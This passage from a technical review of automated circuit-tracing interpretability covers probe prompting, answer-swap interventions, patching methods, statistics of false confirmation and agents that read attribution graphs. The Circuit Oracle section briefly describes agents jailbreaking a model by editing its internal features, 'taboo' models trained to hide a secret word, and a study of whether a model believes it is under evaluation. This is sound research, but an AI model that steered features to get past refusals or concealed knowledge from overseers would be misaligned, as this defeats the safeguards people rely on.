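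A language model then lists the main concepts in the prompt and its answer, and writes a short probe prompt for each, usually four or five in all. The probes keep the general form of the original sentence but put the concepts in different positions. For the Dallas prompt, they include "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas" and "The capital city of Texas is Austin".

Next, the software runs the probes and records where each feature is active. A single prompt is not enough to tell what a feature does. One feature seems to prepare the model to name a capital, but on the Dallas prompt it looked like a detector for the word "is", because it was active only on that word, the last in the prompt. In a probe that ended with "for a state is the capital city", its activation rose to about 63 on "the", just before "capital". It was also active on the "is" before "Austin".

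Fixed rules use these records to assign each feature one of four roles. One role is for features that are always most active on the same content word, and another is for features that are most active on a family of related content words. A feature that is active across much of the sentence counts as a relationship. If a feature in the later half of the model is most active on words like "is" or "the", the software searches up to seven tokens away for the content word that goes with them and labels the feature "Say" plus that word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

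Fixed rules let an analyst look up why a feature ended up in its group. They are also fairly stable, since moving any of the main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. But four roles are a simplification, as standard clustering methods found between 8 and 13 natural groups in the same measurements.

### Testing the groups by swapping answers

The first version used five prompts and had no interventions. It scored groups partly by how often their features were most active on the same token. On that measure, probe prompting scored 0.425 and clusters based on activation similarity scored 0.183. This result is close to circular, since probe prompting uses that token to form the groups.

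For the 2026 version, Birardi and Paulo tested whether they could switch Gemma's answer by changing the features in the groups. They used 82 entities: 50 cities whose state capital the model must name, 10 book characters with their authors, 12 products with their companies' founders, and 10 paintings with their painters' first names. To swap Texas for California, they set features from the Texas graph's groups to −2 times their value and added features from the California graph's groups at 20 times their value. A swap counted as successful if the new answer appeared in Gemma's continuation.

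Making the old answer disappear proves very little, because almost any large disturbance can do that. The old answer disappeared in 92.8% of the state swaps with the labelled groups and in 83.4% of swaps with random features. For books, random features removed it more often than the labelled ones did. Producing a specific new answer, however, requires features that carry information about that answer.

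Birardi and Paulo therefore count new answers and use two controls. The matched-random control has the same number of features in each layer as the labelled set, but takes them from outside every group related to the domain's concepts. If it did as well as the labelled set, the labels would not matter. The other control checks whether influential features would work whatever their labels. It takes features in order of influence until their total matches that of the labelled set,

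$$K = \min\left\{k : \sum_{i=1}^{k} I_{(i)} \geq B\right\},$$

where $I_{(i)}$ is the influence of the $i$-th most influential feature and $B$ is the total influence of the labelled features.

Each domain has three kinds of groups, which for state capitals represent the city, the state and the capital. Birardi and Paulo tried all seven combinations of these for every pair, searched for a better strength if a swap failed, and counted the best result. The table also gives the success rate for the best fixed combination at the standard strength.

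| Domain | Pairs | Best fixed combination | Best result per pair | Matched random | Matched influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 43.6% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 66.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 34.1% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 6.7% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

For three of the domains, the labels clearly identify features that matter. The random control used only three sets of features per pair instead of seven combinations, but this can't explain the gap. Birardi and Paulo also report that a single random set succeeded 4.6% of the time on state capitals, which is hard to reconcile with 0.7% for the best of three. Even at 4.6%, seven independent tries would succeed at least once in only 28% of cases.

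The result for paintings is weak. On the 56 pairs that the influence control covered, the labelled groups succeeded in 16.1% of cases and the control in 7.1%, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.23$). Some swaps also counted as successes under a lenient standard. One swap from Seurat to Monet counted even though "Claude" reached a probability of only about 6% and "Georges" remained far more likely.

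Some of the published results are inconsistent. The success rate for products is 41.7% in the main results and 50.0% in the comparison with the influence control. In the workshop abstract *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo report 45,596 interventions instead of 44,596 and claim that steering had the predicted effect in all four domains. These discrepancies don't change the large gaps for state capitals and books.

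Comparing the combinations may also help an analyst decide which groups to examine. Averaged over the domains, groups for the intermediate concept redirected the answer in 28.5% of swaps, compared with 24.7% for groups for the answer and 4.8% for groups for the word in the prompt. For state capitals, adding the city group to the state and capital groups lowered the success rate from 43.6% to 31.5%.

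### Comparison with a person's Dallas graph

Birardi and Paulo had a human-annotated graph only for the Dallas prompt. They used Dallas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source. The features to suppress always came from probe prompting, so the comparison covers only the features meant to produce the answer "Austin".

| Features used to produce "Austin" | Successful sources, out of 49 | Features amplified per run |
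|---|---|---|
| Probe prompting | 40 | 96.5 |
| Human annotation | 38 | 4.0 |
| 100 most influential features | 6 | 100 |
| Human annotation with the names shuffled | 0 | 3.4 |

The human annotator achieved almost the same result with far fewer features, using 21 or 22 in five groups, while probe prompting sorted 458 into eight. The larger set accounts for more of the computation, with a completeness score of 0.83 compared with 0.70. But an analyst would understand the Texas step much faster from the human annotation.

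The shuffled names are a useful control because that condition also had seven combinations to try. In a discarded run, Birardi and Paulo used probe prompting's labels to choose combinations within the sets of most influential features. The 21 most influential features then succeeded for 63% of sources, compared with 6% without the labels. Labels on a small number of features may therefore give an analyst most of the benefit.

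In the first version, 25 of 39 features from the Dallas graph kept their role on the Oakland prompt. In the larger study, Birardi and Paulo found that this pair was more similar than about 93% of state pairs, and that the average similarity was 10 to 15 percentage points lower. An analyst can therefore reuse fewer labels on the next prompt than one would expect from the first result.

### What a wrong label does

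Sorting features by description assumes that features with similar descriptions have similar roles. When GPT-5 mini saw the evidence for a feature and ten descriptions, it picked the right description 79.9% of the time. If that means roughly one description in five is wrong, a group of 26 features, the average size when the model sorts the whole graph, would contain about five that don't belong. The group's name would probably stay the same, because most of its members would still fit it. But an intervention on the group would also change those five features, so if the group were named Texas, the analyst could attribute an effect to Texas that the misplaced features caused.

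Later steps would not reveal a wrong label, because GPT-5 mini does not return to the text passages once it has written the descriptions. It also sees the prompt and the likely answers while it sorts the features, so a wrong label that fits the expected explanation is the hardest to notice. ADAG avoids part of this problem because its groups don't depend on the labels.

Probe prompting relies on a language model to list the relevant concepts in advance. Suppose Gemma reached "Austin" partly through a feature for live music. If no probe mentioned music, the software would name that feature after some other word or leave it out, and the analyst would not see that path. The method also needs lists of words like "is" and "the" for each language. The English version produced incoherent results on a French prompt until its developers added French words to the lists.

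Unlike sorting descriptions, the swap test can reveal a wrong label. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, the groups for the company should have led Gemma to the founder, Palmer Luckey. Instead it produced "Rift", the name of the product, which suggests that the features represented the product. In another case, groups for Kansas led to Hutchinson, a city in Kansas but not its capital. However, the test requires a set of similar prompts with known answers, which a person investigating one unusual output seldom has. Without such prompts, the groups from probe prompting are as untested as those from descriptions.

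A feature's label can also change from one prompt to another. Among features shared by two state graphs, 7.3% had unrelated labels in the two graphs. For books the figure was 39.7%, though Birardi and Paulo think this is partly because literary names are difficult to match.

Both methods cost little compared with paying an analyst for an hour or two. Sorting features by description costs less than a dollar per graph. Probe prompting takes 14 to 24 minutes on one L4 GPU, including computing the graph, but the full set of swap tests took about 160 hours of H100 time. Neither team measured how long a person then takes to check the groups. It probably makes sense to sort by description first, read the result, and use probe prompts only on the few groups that the explanation depends on.

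## Testing whether a proposed mechanism is real

After grouping and labelling the features, the analyst can propose a mechanism, such as a path from Dallas through Texas to "Austin". The graph describes the local replacement model, so the mechanism is only a hypothesis about the original model until an intervention supports it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement model to a model organism in biology. Results in mice are evidence about people only to the extent that mice and people work alike, and similar behaviour is not enough to establish that.

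Software can run interventions quickly, but an experiment can appear to confirm a mechanism that the model does not use.

### Running an intervention

The analyst first chooses a supernode and a strength $M$, and the software multiplies the activation $a$ of each feature in the supernode by $M$. A strength of 0 removes the feature, and −1 reverses the sign of its activation. The activation changes by $(M-1)a$, so a strength of −1 changes it twice as much as removal does, and −5 changes it six times as much.

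With a cross-layer transcoder, the analyst also has to choose a range of layers to intervene on, because each feature writes to many layers. Adding the change at every layer as the model runs could count it twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model the activity in layer 2 causes the activity in layer 3. The change at layer 2 would then already alter layer 3, and adding the feature's own change there would double the effect.

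Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching. For each layer $k$ in the range, the software takes the MLP output $\mathbf{y}^k$ from the ordinary run and computes

$$\mathbf{y}^{k}_{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{y}^{k} + \sum_{s \in S}(M-1)\,a_s\,\mathbf{w}_s^{k},$$

where $S$ is the supernode and $\mathbf{w}_s^k$ is the vector that feature $s$ writes to layer $k$. It then runs the model with the MLP outputs in the range clamped, or held, at these values. The layers after the range run normally and respond to the change. The attention patterns stay as they were, so the experiment misses any effect that depends on the model attending to different words.

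Iterative patching instead recomputes the features inside the range so they can respond too. This captures more of the supernode's effect, but errors build up as the software repeatedly converts the model's activity into features and back. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching to test a particular edge because it changes less at once.

Finally, the analyst compares the new activity of the other supernodes and the new output probabilities with what they expected from the graph. Outside researchers can do all this in a browser because Neuronpedia's *Graph Updates* added controls for changing nodes and supernodes directly from the graph.

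### Effects that the method guarantees

Suppose the graph contains a chain in which A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the probability of the output. In the Dallas graph, these could be the Dallas, Texas and "say Austin" features. Ameisen and colleagues point out that inhibiting A lowers B almost automatically, so a drop in B is weaker confirmation of the first link than it seems.

This is because B is a transcoder feature, not a part of the original model. The software computes B's activity by applying B's encoder weights to the model's residual stream. The intervention adds a change along A's decoder vectors to that stream, and the fixed attention patterns carry it to B's position. The software used the same decoder vectors, attention patterns and encoder to calculate the edge from A to B, so B's pre-activation changes by about $(M-1)A_{A \to B}$ whether or not the original model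 uses B. If the range ends at the layer where B takes its input, the measured change is guaranteed to agree with the edge.

The effect on C is informative if the range ends before the layers that should turn B's activity into C's. Those layers then run normally, so any change in C must come from the original model's own MLPs.

In an invented example, A has an edge of 3 to B and a direct edge of 0.5 to C, and B has an edge of 4 to C. B's threshold is 2. The table shows how removing A changes the pre-activations.

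| | Before | After, if the model uses the chain | After, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

B becomes inactive in both cases, so we learn nothing about the original model by measuring it. C falls by 0.5 in both cases because of the direct edge, so only the further fall of 4 is evidence for the chain.

Lindsey and colleagues consider the effect on the model's output the most important evidence, partly because these guarantees do not affect it. In the Dallas experiment, the output's change from "Austin" to other state capitals is therefore better evidence than the drop in the Texas features' activation.

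The choice of range also leads to predictions. In the graph for completing "DAG", the "Analytics" features mostly act through features in layer 13 and later, such as "say _A" and "say DAG". Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect on the output to level off as they extended the range towards layer 13, then shrink because the longer range would clamp more of the later steps. A curve with this shape is less likely to occur by accident than a fall in one probability.

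### How well graphs predict interventions

To measure how often the graphs are right, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded the effect on later features. They compared each effect with the removed feature's influence on the later one in the graph. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. In the examples they plotted, few pairs of features had a large influence but no effect, or the reverse.

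This supports using the graph to decide which features to examine, but is weaker evidence about mechanisms. Influence has no sign, so the researchers compared it with the absolute size of the effect. If the graph showed one feature exciting another when it actually inhibited it, the result would still count as evidence for the graph. Each intervention also covered the feature's own layer and the next two, so some effects on nearby features were guaranteed. A separate correlation for pairs of features further apart would be more useful.

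A second test compared the local replacement model with the original under the same disturbance. The researchers changed the activity at one token position in both models, then subtracted each model's ordinary activity to find how the change had spread. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These numbers fit together if the changes, $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, are equally large:

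$$\frac{\|\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{u}\|^2} = 1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4.$$

On that reading, the change in the replacement model after one layer is about the right size, but its direction is off by about 37 degrees.

As a change passes through more layers, the local replacement model gets gradually worse at predicting its direction and becomes badly wrong about its size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the size goes wrong because the replacement model holds the normalisation denominators constant, whereas the original model recalculates them and so rescales the change. Larger transcoders did slightly worse, so adding features doesn't seem to solve the problem. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar errors in direction, though these built up slightly faster in the largest ones.

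These results seem to conflict with the many case studies in which interventions worked. One explanation is that the case studies test much less, checking only whether changing whole supernodes makes other supernodes and the output go up or down. A claim that the Texas features support "Austin" can pass such a test even if most of the graph's numbers are wrong several layers later.

### The right output from the wrong mechanism

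Ameisen and colleagues train their transcoders to be accurate and sparse, but not explicitly to use the original model's mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows one result of this in a toy model with true-or-false inputs and a known mechanism. The cross-layer transcoder represented a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step circuits, which matched the model's behaviour but hid the intermediate steps. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary, and the researchers say they are adding case studies.

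Sparsity can encourage this, as a smaller invented example shows. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ each be 1 or −1. A network's first layer computes $ab$ and $cd$, and its second layer multiplies them to get $abcd$. A faithful transcoder could have four first-layer features for the combinations of $a$ and $b$, four more for the combinations of $c$ and $d$, and four second-layer features for the combinations of $ab$ and $cd$. Three of these features would be active on each input.

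A cross-layer transcoder could instead have 16 first-layer features, one for each possible input. Each would write the correct values of $ab$ and $cd$ to the first layer's output and the correct value of $abcd$ to the second layer's output. Only one feature would be active at a time, so a penalty on the number of active features favours this version, even though its graph omits the second step.

Interventions on these features might not reveal the mistake. Suppose all four inputs are 1 and the analyst multiplies the active feature by −1. If the intervention covers both layers, the final product becomes −1 because the intervention sets it directly. If it covers only the first layer, $ab$ and $cd$ both become −1, and the network multiplies them to get 1, as before. The graph predicts both results correctly. Flipping the sign of $ab$ alone would expose the error, because the network's answer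 would change to −1 even though the graph has no path from $ab$ to the answer.

This transcoder makes no reconstruction errors, so its replacement and completeness scores would both be 1. These scores measure only how much the features cover. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902, compared with 0.577 and 0.894 for a version that selects active features layer by layer. The improvement leaves fewer dead ends for the analyst, but it doesn't show that the graphs are more faithful.

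Matching outputs can mislead in the same way. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) finds that a replacement model's top token matched the original's 98.7% of the time, and concludes that poor transcoder quality cannot explain why some circuits seem to be absent from the smallest model studied. The agreement makes a poor transcoder less likely, but a transcoder that skips steps in the original model's computation could match just as often.

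Several other 2026 studies have compared one kind of accuracy with another:

- *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes how well a transcoder reproduces each layer from how well the whole replacement model reproduces the original. Transcoders had layer errors in the same range as replacements built from the model's own neurons, but their output probabilities were much further from the original's.
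- *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) tests transcoders that capture how a reasoning model differs from its base model. The researchers swapped only some of the reasoning model's layers for the adapted ones, which works only if the two sets of layers are compatible. Without one term in the training objective, the error in the internal activity stayed low, but the outputs of these mixed models became much worse.
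- *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a test model whose true features are known. The transcoder's reconstruction error was only 1%, but the vectors that its features write had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, an angle of about 45 degrees.

The last result is still better than the sparse autoencoder's 0.465, so transcoders may well be the best available option. But a low reconstruction error clearly doesn't remove the need for interventions.

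A preliminary note from July 2025 in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes transcoders that fail to learn the true mechanism of a toy model for computing absolute values. As a possible remedy, it briefly considers training them to match the model's Jacobian, the matrix of how each output responds to a small change in each input. For instance, a feature that outputs 3 whenever the input is 3 gives the correct absolute value, but its output doesn't rise when the input rises slightly. Training on outputs alone wouldn't penalise that difference, but matching the Jacobian would.

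Researchers can also compare a graph with a mechanism found by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* did this for GPT-2 Small on a task where the model must produce a number larger than the one in the prompt. The cross-layer transcoders contained relevant features, including unexpected ones for whether a number is odd or even, but the results also differed from the circuit researchers described in 2023. Such comparisons are possible only for the few behaviours that people have already studied closely.

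### How a search produces false confirmation

The analyst can adjust the strength of an intervention and the range of layers it covers, which gives a wrong hypothesis many chances to pass the test. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of strengths "somewhat ad-hoc". To change the model's answer, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original value, because removing them had too little effect. When they added features from another prompt, they often used activations far above the usual level. They also typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

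It can be reasonable to disturb features strongly when testing a mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features play the expected roles but that the experiments capture these roles incompletely. Constrained patching, for example, leaves out whatever a feature writes after the chosen range of layers. But a strong disturbance can also change the answer for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.

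If a wrong hypothesis has a chance $p$ of passing at each of $k$ independent settings, its chance of passing at least once is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Five strengths and ten ranges give 50 settings. If $p$ is 5%, the chance of at least one false confirmation is 92%. Neighbouring settings give similar results, so the real figure would be lower. If the 50 settings were equivalent to five independent ones, the chance would be 23%.

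False positives matter more with automation, because software can run this search on every proposed mechanism. Suppose that 30 of 100 proposed mechanisms are real and that 27 of those pass. If 23% of the 70 wrong ones also pass, 16 of the 43 confirmed mechanisms are false. With a 5% false-positive rate, only three or four would be false. An analyst who trusted the first set of results would save time on testing but would be wrong about more than a third of the confirmed mechanisms.

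One solution is to give control features the same search. The software picks random sets of features with the same number in each layer, tries every strength and range on each set, and keeps the best result. If $b$ of $m$ control sets do at least as well as the real supernode, the probability of such a result by chance is about

$$\frac{1+b}{1+m}.$$

If 4 of 99 control sets match the supernode's effect, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 5%. The matched-random control in Birardi and Paulo's swap experiments serves the same purpose, although it had fewer tries than the labelled groups. The controls should also disturb the model's activity about as much as the supernode intervention does, since larger disturbances are more likely to change the answer.

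Another safeguard is to fix the predictions in advance. Lindsey and colleagues did this for their labels and groups, and strengths and ranges need to be fixed in advance too. In their study of planning, Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions that could each fail. As Birardi and Paulo summarise them, the model's internal activity must predict the planned word before the model produces it, and changing that activity must affect the word.

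An experiment on 36 + 59 shows why the timing matters. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. One possible explanation, that the model added the remaining 9 to itself, fits this result because 9 + 9 ends in 8, but it does not fit the next one. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, yet Haiku answered 91. Anyone who had seen only the first result could have reported that explanation as the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

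Testing on held-out prompts protects against settings that work only by luck. The analyst chooses the strength and range on a few prompts, then uses the same settings on new ones. If a wrong mechanism had a 20% chance of success on each new prompt, it would have less than a 0.1% chance of succeeding on at least seven out of ten.

### Choosing a test and interpreting the result

Software can do nearly all the repetitive work. Testing eight supernodes at 50 settings, with 20 control sets for each supernode, takes 8,400 runs. At one second per run, that is about two hours and 20 minutes of computing, during which the analyst can do something else. ADAG already changed every cluster in a circuit and used a language model to judge the answers.

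Choosing a test that separates a hypothesis from its rivals takes more judgement than running it. Lindsey and colleagues proposed that Haiku plans the rhyme word "rabbit" at the line break. They had to recognise that position mattered, because "rabbit" features might raise the probability of "rabbit" wherever someone activates them. They therefore suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature at one token position after another. Only the change at the line break affected the final word.

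In the addition study, the graph shows one path for the last digit and another for the rough size of the sum. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number weakened the first path and left most of the second intact. Suppressing the features for the rough size of the numbers did the opposite. A general disturbance would probably have damaged both paths each time, so the two experiments together are much stronger evidence than either one alone.

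Partial effects are harder to interpret. In the "DAG" graph, multiplying the value of the "say _A" supernode by −1 hardly changed the output, but multiplying it by −5 had an effect. Ameisen and colleagues explain the weak response partly by the supernode's size, because it has one feature while "say D_" has six. It also acts on the output indirectly, through the "say DA" features. This explanation is plausible, but a supernode that the model hardly uses could produce the same results. An analyst could distinguish the explanations by checking whether the "say DA" features fall first, and whether a control feature of the same size has a similar effect at −5.

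Automating the runs therefore saves the most time on well-understood questions, such as which state's capital the model will name. For an unfamiliar behaviour, the analyst still has to think of the alternatives, and no one has published an estimate of how much of the testing time this takes.

### Human labels as a standard

Researchers often judge software by how closely its labels match people's, but people also make mistakes. For example, Ameisen and colleagues mistook the "6 + 9" feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5.

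The wrong label would have removed a step from the explanation. The pre-activation of a feature that reads the two numbers directly is a contribution from one number plus a contribution from the other. Writing $h(x,y)$ for the pre-activation on $x+y$, this means that

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

If the feature is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left exceed its threshold. At least one term on the right must also exceed it, so the feature would also be active on a sum of 4 or 6. A general "sum is 5" feature therefore cannot arise in one step. The model first needs features for particular pairs, such as "6 + 9", which later features can combine.

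Intervening on the feature in the prompt 36 + 59 would not have exposed the mistake, because suppressing it makes "95" less likely whether the feature represents "6 + 9" or any sum ending in 5. Checking the feature on 37 + 58 would distinguish the two labels, since that sum is also 95 but the feature would be active only if it represented any sum ending in 5. Interventions can show whether a feature affects the answer, but they often cannot show which of two similar labels is right.

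Ameisen and colleagues also had trouble telling from text examples whether a feature responds to only a few inputs or just seems to because those inputs are common in the dataset. Errors of either kind make human labels an imperfect standard for scoring automation. If 10% of the human labels were wrong, a perfect labeller would match only 90% of them, while software that copied the human mistakes would score higher. The same problem arises when someone scores an AI agent against a human analysis. Where researchers cannot chart a feature's activity on every input, a better test is whether the label predicts the feature's activity on new text, including text for which the most likely alternative label makes a different prediction.

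## Agents that investigate a graph

The methods for grouping and labelling features follow the same steps on every graph. An agent is a language model that calls a tool, reads the result and then decides what to examine next. In the sum 60 + 16, Patel and colleagues' procedure could not tell apart two nodes for the digit 6. An agent could follow each node's edges and find that only one node feeds the features for the last digit.

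An agent could take over work that fixed procedures leave to the analyst, such as choosing which path to follow, proposing a mechanism and designing an experiment that might refute it. It is hard to measure how well current agents do this, partly because their training data may include the papers that describe the best-known mechanisms.

### Circuit Oracle

*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026), presented at two workshops of the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a system of several agents that answers questions about a language model by reading its attribution graphs. The user asks a question in plain language, such as whether spurious features drive a prediction, and the agents look for the answer by moving through the graph from node to node, which Tan and colleagues call multi-hop traversal.

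The agents are off-the-shelf language models. For each kind of task, they get suitable tools and a "skill", a prompt that explains the task. One tool changes the activity of transcoder features in the model under study, so an agent can test its reading of the graph. Researchers can investigate a new kind of question by writing another skill, without training a model.

The invented Dallas graph from the section on pruning illustrates such a walk. To find out whether the model used the state (Texas), an agent could start at "Austin" and see that 60% of its input comes from "say Austin". It could then look at the inputs to "say Austin", which are 60% from the token "Dallas" and 40% from the Texas feature. Finally, it could inhibit the Texas feature and check whether the answer changes. Pruning at the default threshold removed this feature, but an agent that reads the unpruned graph compares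 it only with the other inputs to "say Austin", where a 40% share is hard to overlook.

How much reading this saves depends on how many branches the agent follows. If it examines the $b$ largest inputs of every node it reaches and goes back $d$ steps, it reads at most

$$b + b^2 + \dots + b^d$$

nodes. With three inputs and three steps, that is 39 nodes. With five inputs and four steps it is 780, more than many pruned graphs contain. But an agent that follows few branches may miss the mechanism. If it had a 90% chance of including the right node at each step, it would find a complete three-step path 73% of the time.

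Tan and colleagues tested Circuit Oracle on three tasks that stand in for safety questions:

- Detecting spurious features in the circuit of a probe, a small classifier that works from a model's internal activity. For example, a probe for people's professions might rely on features for gender because the two went together in its training data.
- Finding hidden knowledge in "taboo" models. Fine-tuning has taught these models to give hints about a secret word without ever using it.
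- Jailbreaking a model, which means getting it to answer a request it would normally refuse. Here the agents do it by changing the model's internal features.

These tasks are attractive because scoring them doesn't require an expert to read the graph. A grader only has to check whether the agent named the secret word or whether the model complied with the request. However, an agent can misread the graph and still give the right answer. An agent that also saw hints about leaves and shade could guess "tree" without using the graph. A jailbreak shows that the chosen features can change the model's behaviour, but an agent that makes many attempts at different strengths could also produce one by luck.

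Tan and colleagues report in their abstract that, on all three tasks, Circuit Oracle matched or beat specialised methods that do not use the graph, but they don't say there by how much or on which tasks it did better. The result is encouraging for a general system that needs no training. It is weaker evidence that the graph itself is useful, because methods without the graph may have done about as well on some tasks. The comparison is also with other automated methods, so it doesn't show whether the agents read a graph as well as an experienced analyst would.

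Researchers can also ask about a model's activations without building a graph. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of a model to take the original's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion. Afterwards a user needs only one prompt per question. On 20 taboo models, the oracle found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, however, a method that only prompts the model did better. Someone who only wants to know what a model is hiding may therefore not need a graph. But the oracle's answer doesn't include a path that researchers could test by intervention, and it can mislead. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out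 that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots, where a particular concept can be present in the activations but missing from the answer. The wording of the question can also matter. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the researchers ask an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, and they put the two options in both orders in case the oracle favours the more recent one.

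### Agents that explain published circuits

More detailed evidence about agents comes from work that does not use attribution graphs. The agent starts with a circuit in an older sense of the word, a set of attention heads and MLP layers that together perform a task, and has to explain what each component does.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and tried it on six circuits that researchers had already explained. The best known is for indirect object identification (IOI), in which GPT-2 has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The largest, in LLaMA-7B, has 64 attention heads and tracks which object is in which box.

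The agent studies one component at a time. In each round it reads the latest results, writes down three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments. Its tools show which words a head attends to and which output tokens the model favours partway through its computation. Another tool, activation patching, replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt to show how the answer changes. The agent can also write its own prompts. For instance, to test whether a head in the IOI circuit was specific to giving, it tried a sentence in which one of two people in a park talks to the other.

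The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. At that rate, the 64-head circuit takes about 900 tool calls, which would be tedious for a person. Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions, and GPT-5, as judge, matched the descriptions with the experts' published ones.

Haklay and colleagues found the agent competitive with the experts, but no better overall than a much simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results all at once and wrote its explanation in a single pass. They argue that scoring only the final explanation ignores the agent's main advantage, its ability to test and refine its ideas. That may be right, but better experiments ought to lead to better explanations at least some of the time. Either these circuits were too easy to need further experiments, or the agent did not learn much from them.

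### Recall and doubtful expert labels

Another possibility is that Claude already knew some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the IOI circuit without giving it any results, it listed specific heads by layer and number, and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the circuit. Claude's prior knowledge was easy to miss in the ordinary runs, where it never mentioned that it recognised the task and mostly avoided the published terms. Its explanations also didn't fully match the published ones, so imperfect agreement with a paper doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen it.

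A model can also guess well without remembering a particular paper. For the task about objects in boxes, Claude, without running any experiments, proposed a procedure similar to the published one. There are few plausible ways to do such a simple task, so a good guess needs little evidence.

To separate analysis from recall, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results $r$ with a shuffled copy of them:

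$$r_{\text{noisy}} = (1-\alpha)\,r + \alpha\,r_{\text{shuffled}}.$$

Both systems did much worse on the IOI circuit once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7. Noise would make no difference if Claude relied only on memory, so it was clearly using the results. It is harder to interpret why the scores hardly fell below that level. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the right name. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the right name keeps 27% and some other token may get 63%, so the evidence from one prompt points to the wrong token. If the shuffling picks a different token on each prompt, Claude could still find the right name by comparing prompts. It could also fill the gap from memory, and the scores would be the same in either case.

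The same problem would affect a test of an agent on the Dallas graph, because Anthropic published the Texas step in March 2025 and many papers have repeated it. The secret word of a newly trained taboo model is a safer test of recall, because no earlier publication gives the answer.

Published explanations can also be wrong or incomplete. Researchers had labelled a head in one Pythia-160M circuit a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that described the head accurately would lose points for disagreeing with the paper.

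They therefore propose a measure that needs no expert labels. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should make little difference to the model's output. They swap the weights that determine where each head attends (KQ) separately from those that determine what it writes (OV), and define the distance between the heads as

$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right),$$

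where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much a swap changes the output probabilities. The table gives the average silhouette score, the same measure of cohesion that ADAG's developers used, for five of the circuits.

| Circuit | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | One-pass groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
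| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Coloured objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Objects in boxes | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.24 |

The experts' groups score clearly higher than the automatic groups do on average on three of the five circuits, and slightly higher on the Pythia circuit. Expert accounts therefore seem to be a useful standard, but not every disagreement with them should count as an error. The agent's results varied a lot between runs, and its best grouping for acronyms scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the experts' grouping. An analyst could run the agent several times and keep the most coherent grouping. However, the measure doesn't assess the descriptions, so a coherent group with the wrong explanation would score just as well.

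### Circuits with a known answer

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoids expert labels in a different way. It uses 84 small transformers that earlier researchers built from short computer programs and then retrained so that their weights resemble those of ordinary models. The program shows what each component is supposed to do. For example, one model computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". An MLP layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the next layer takes the average. Khan and colleagues left out two IOI models because an agent might recognise the task.

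Their agent, HyVE, examines a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal by intervention. If the test refutes the proposal, HyVE tries again, taking the failed proposal into account. Finally, it assigns each component one of five general roles, such as "aggregator", writes a more specific description, and explains what the whole model does. Two language models score the written answers against the known answers, and the lower score is used.

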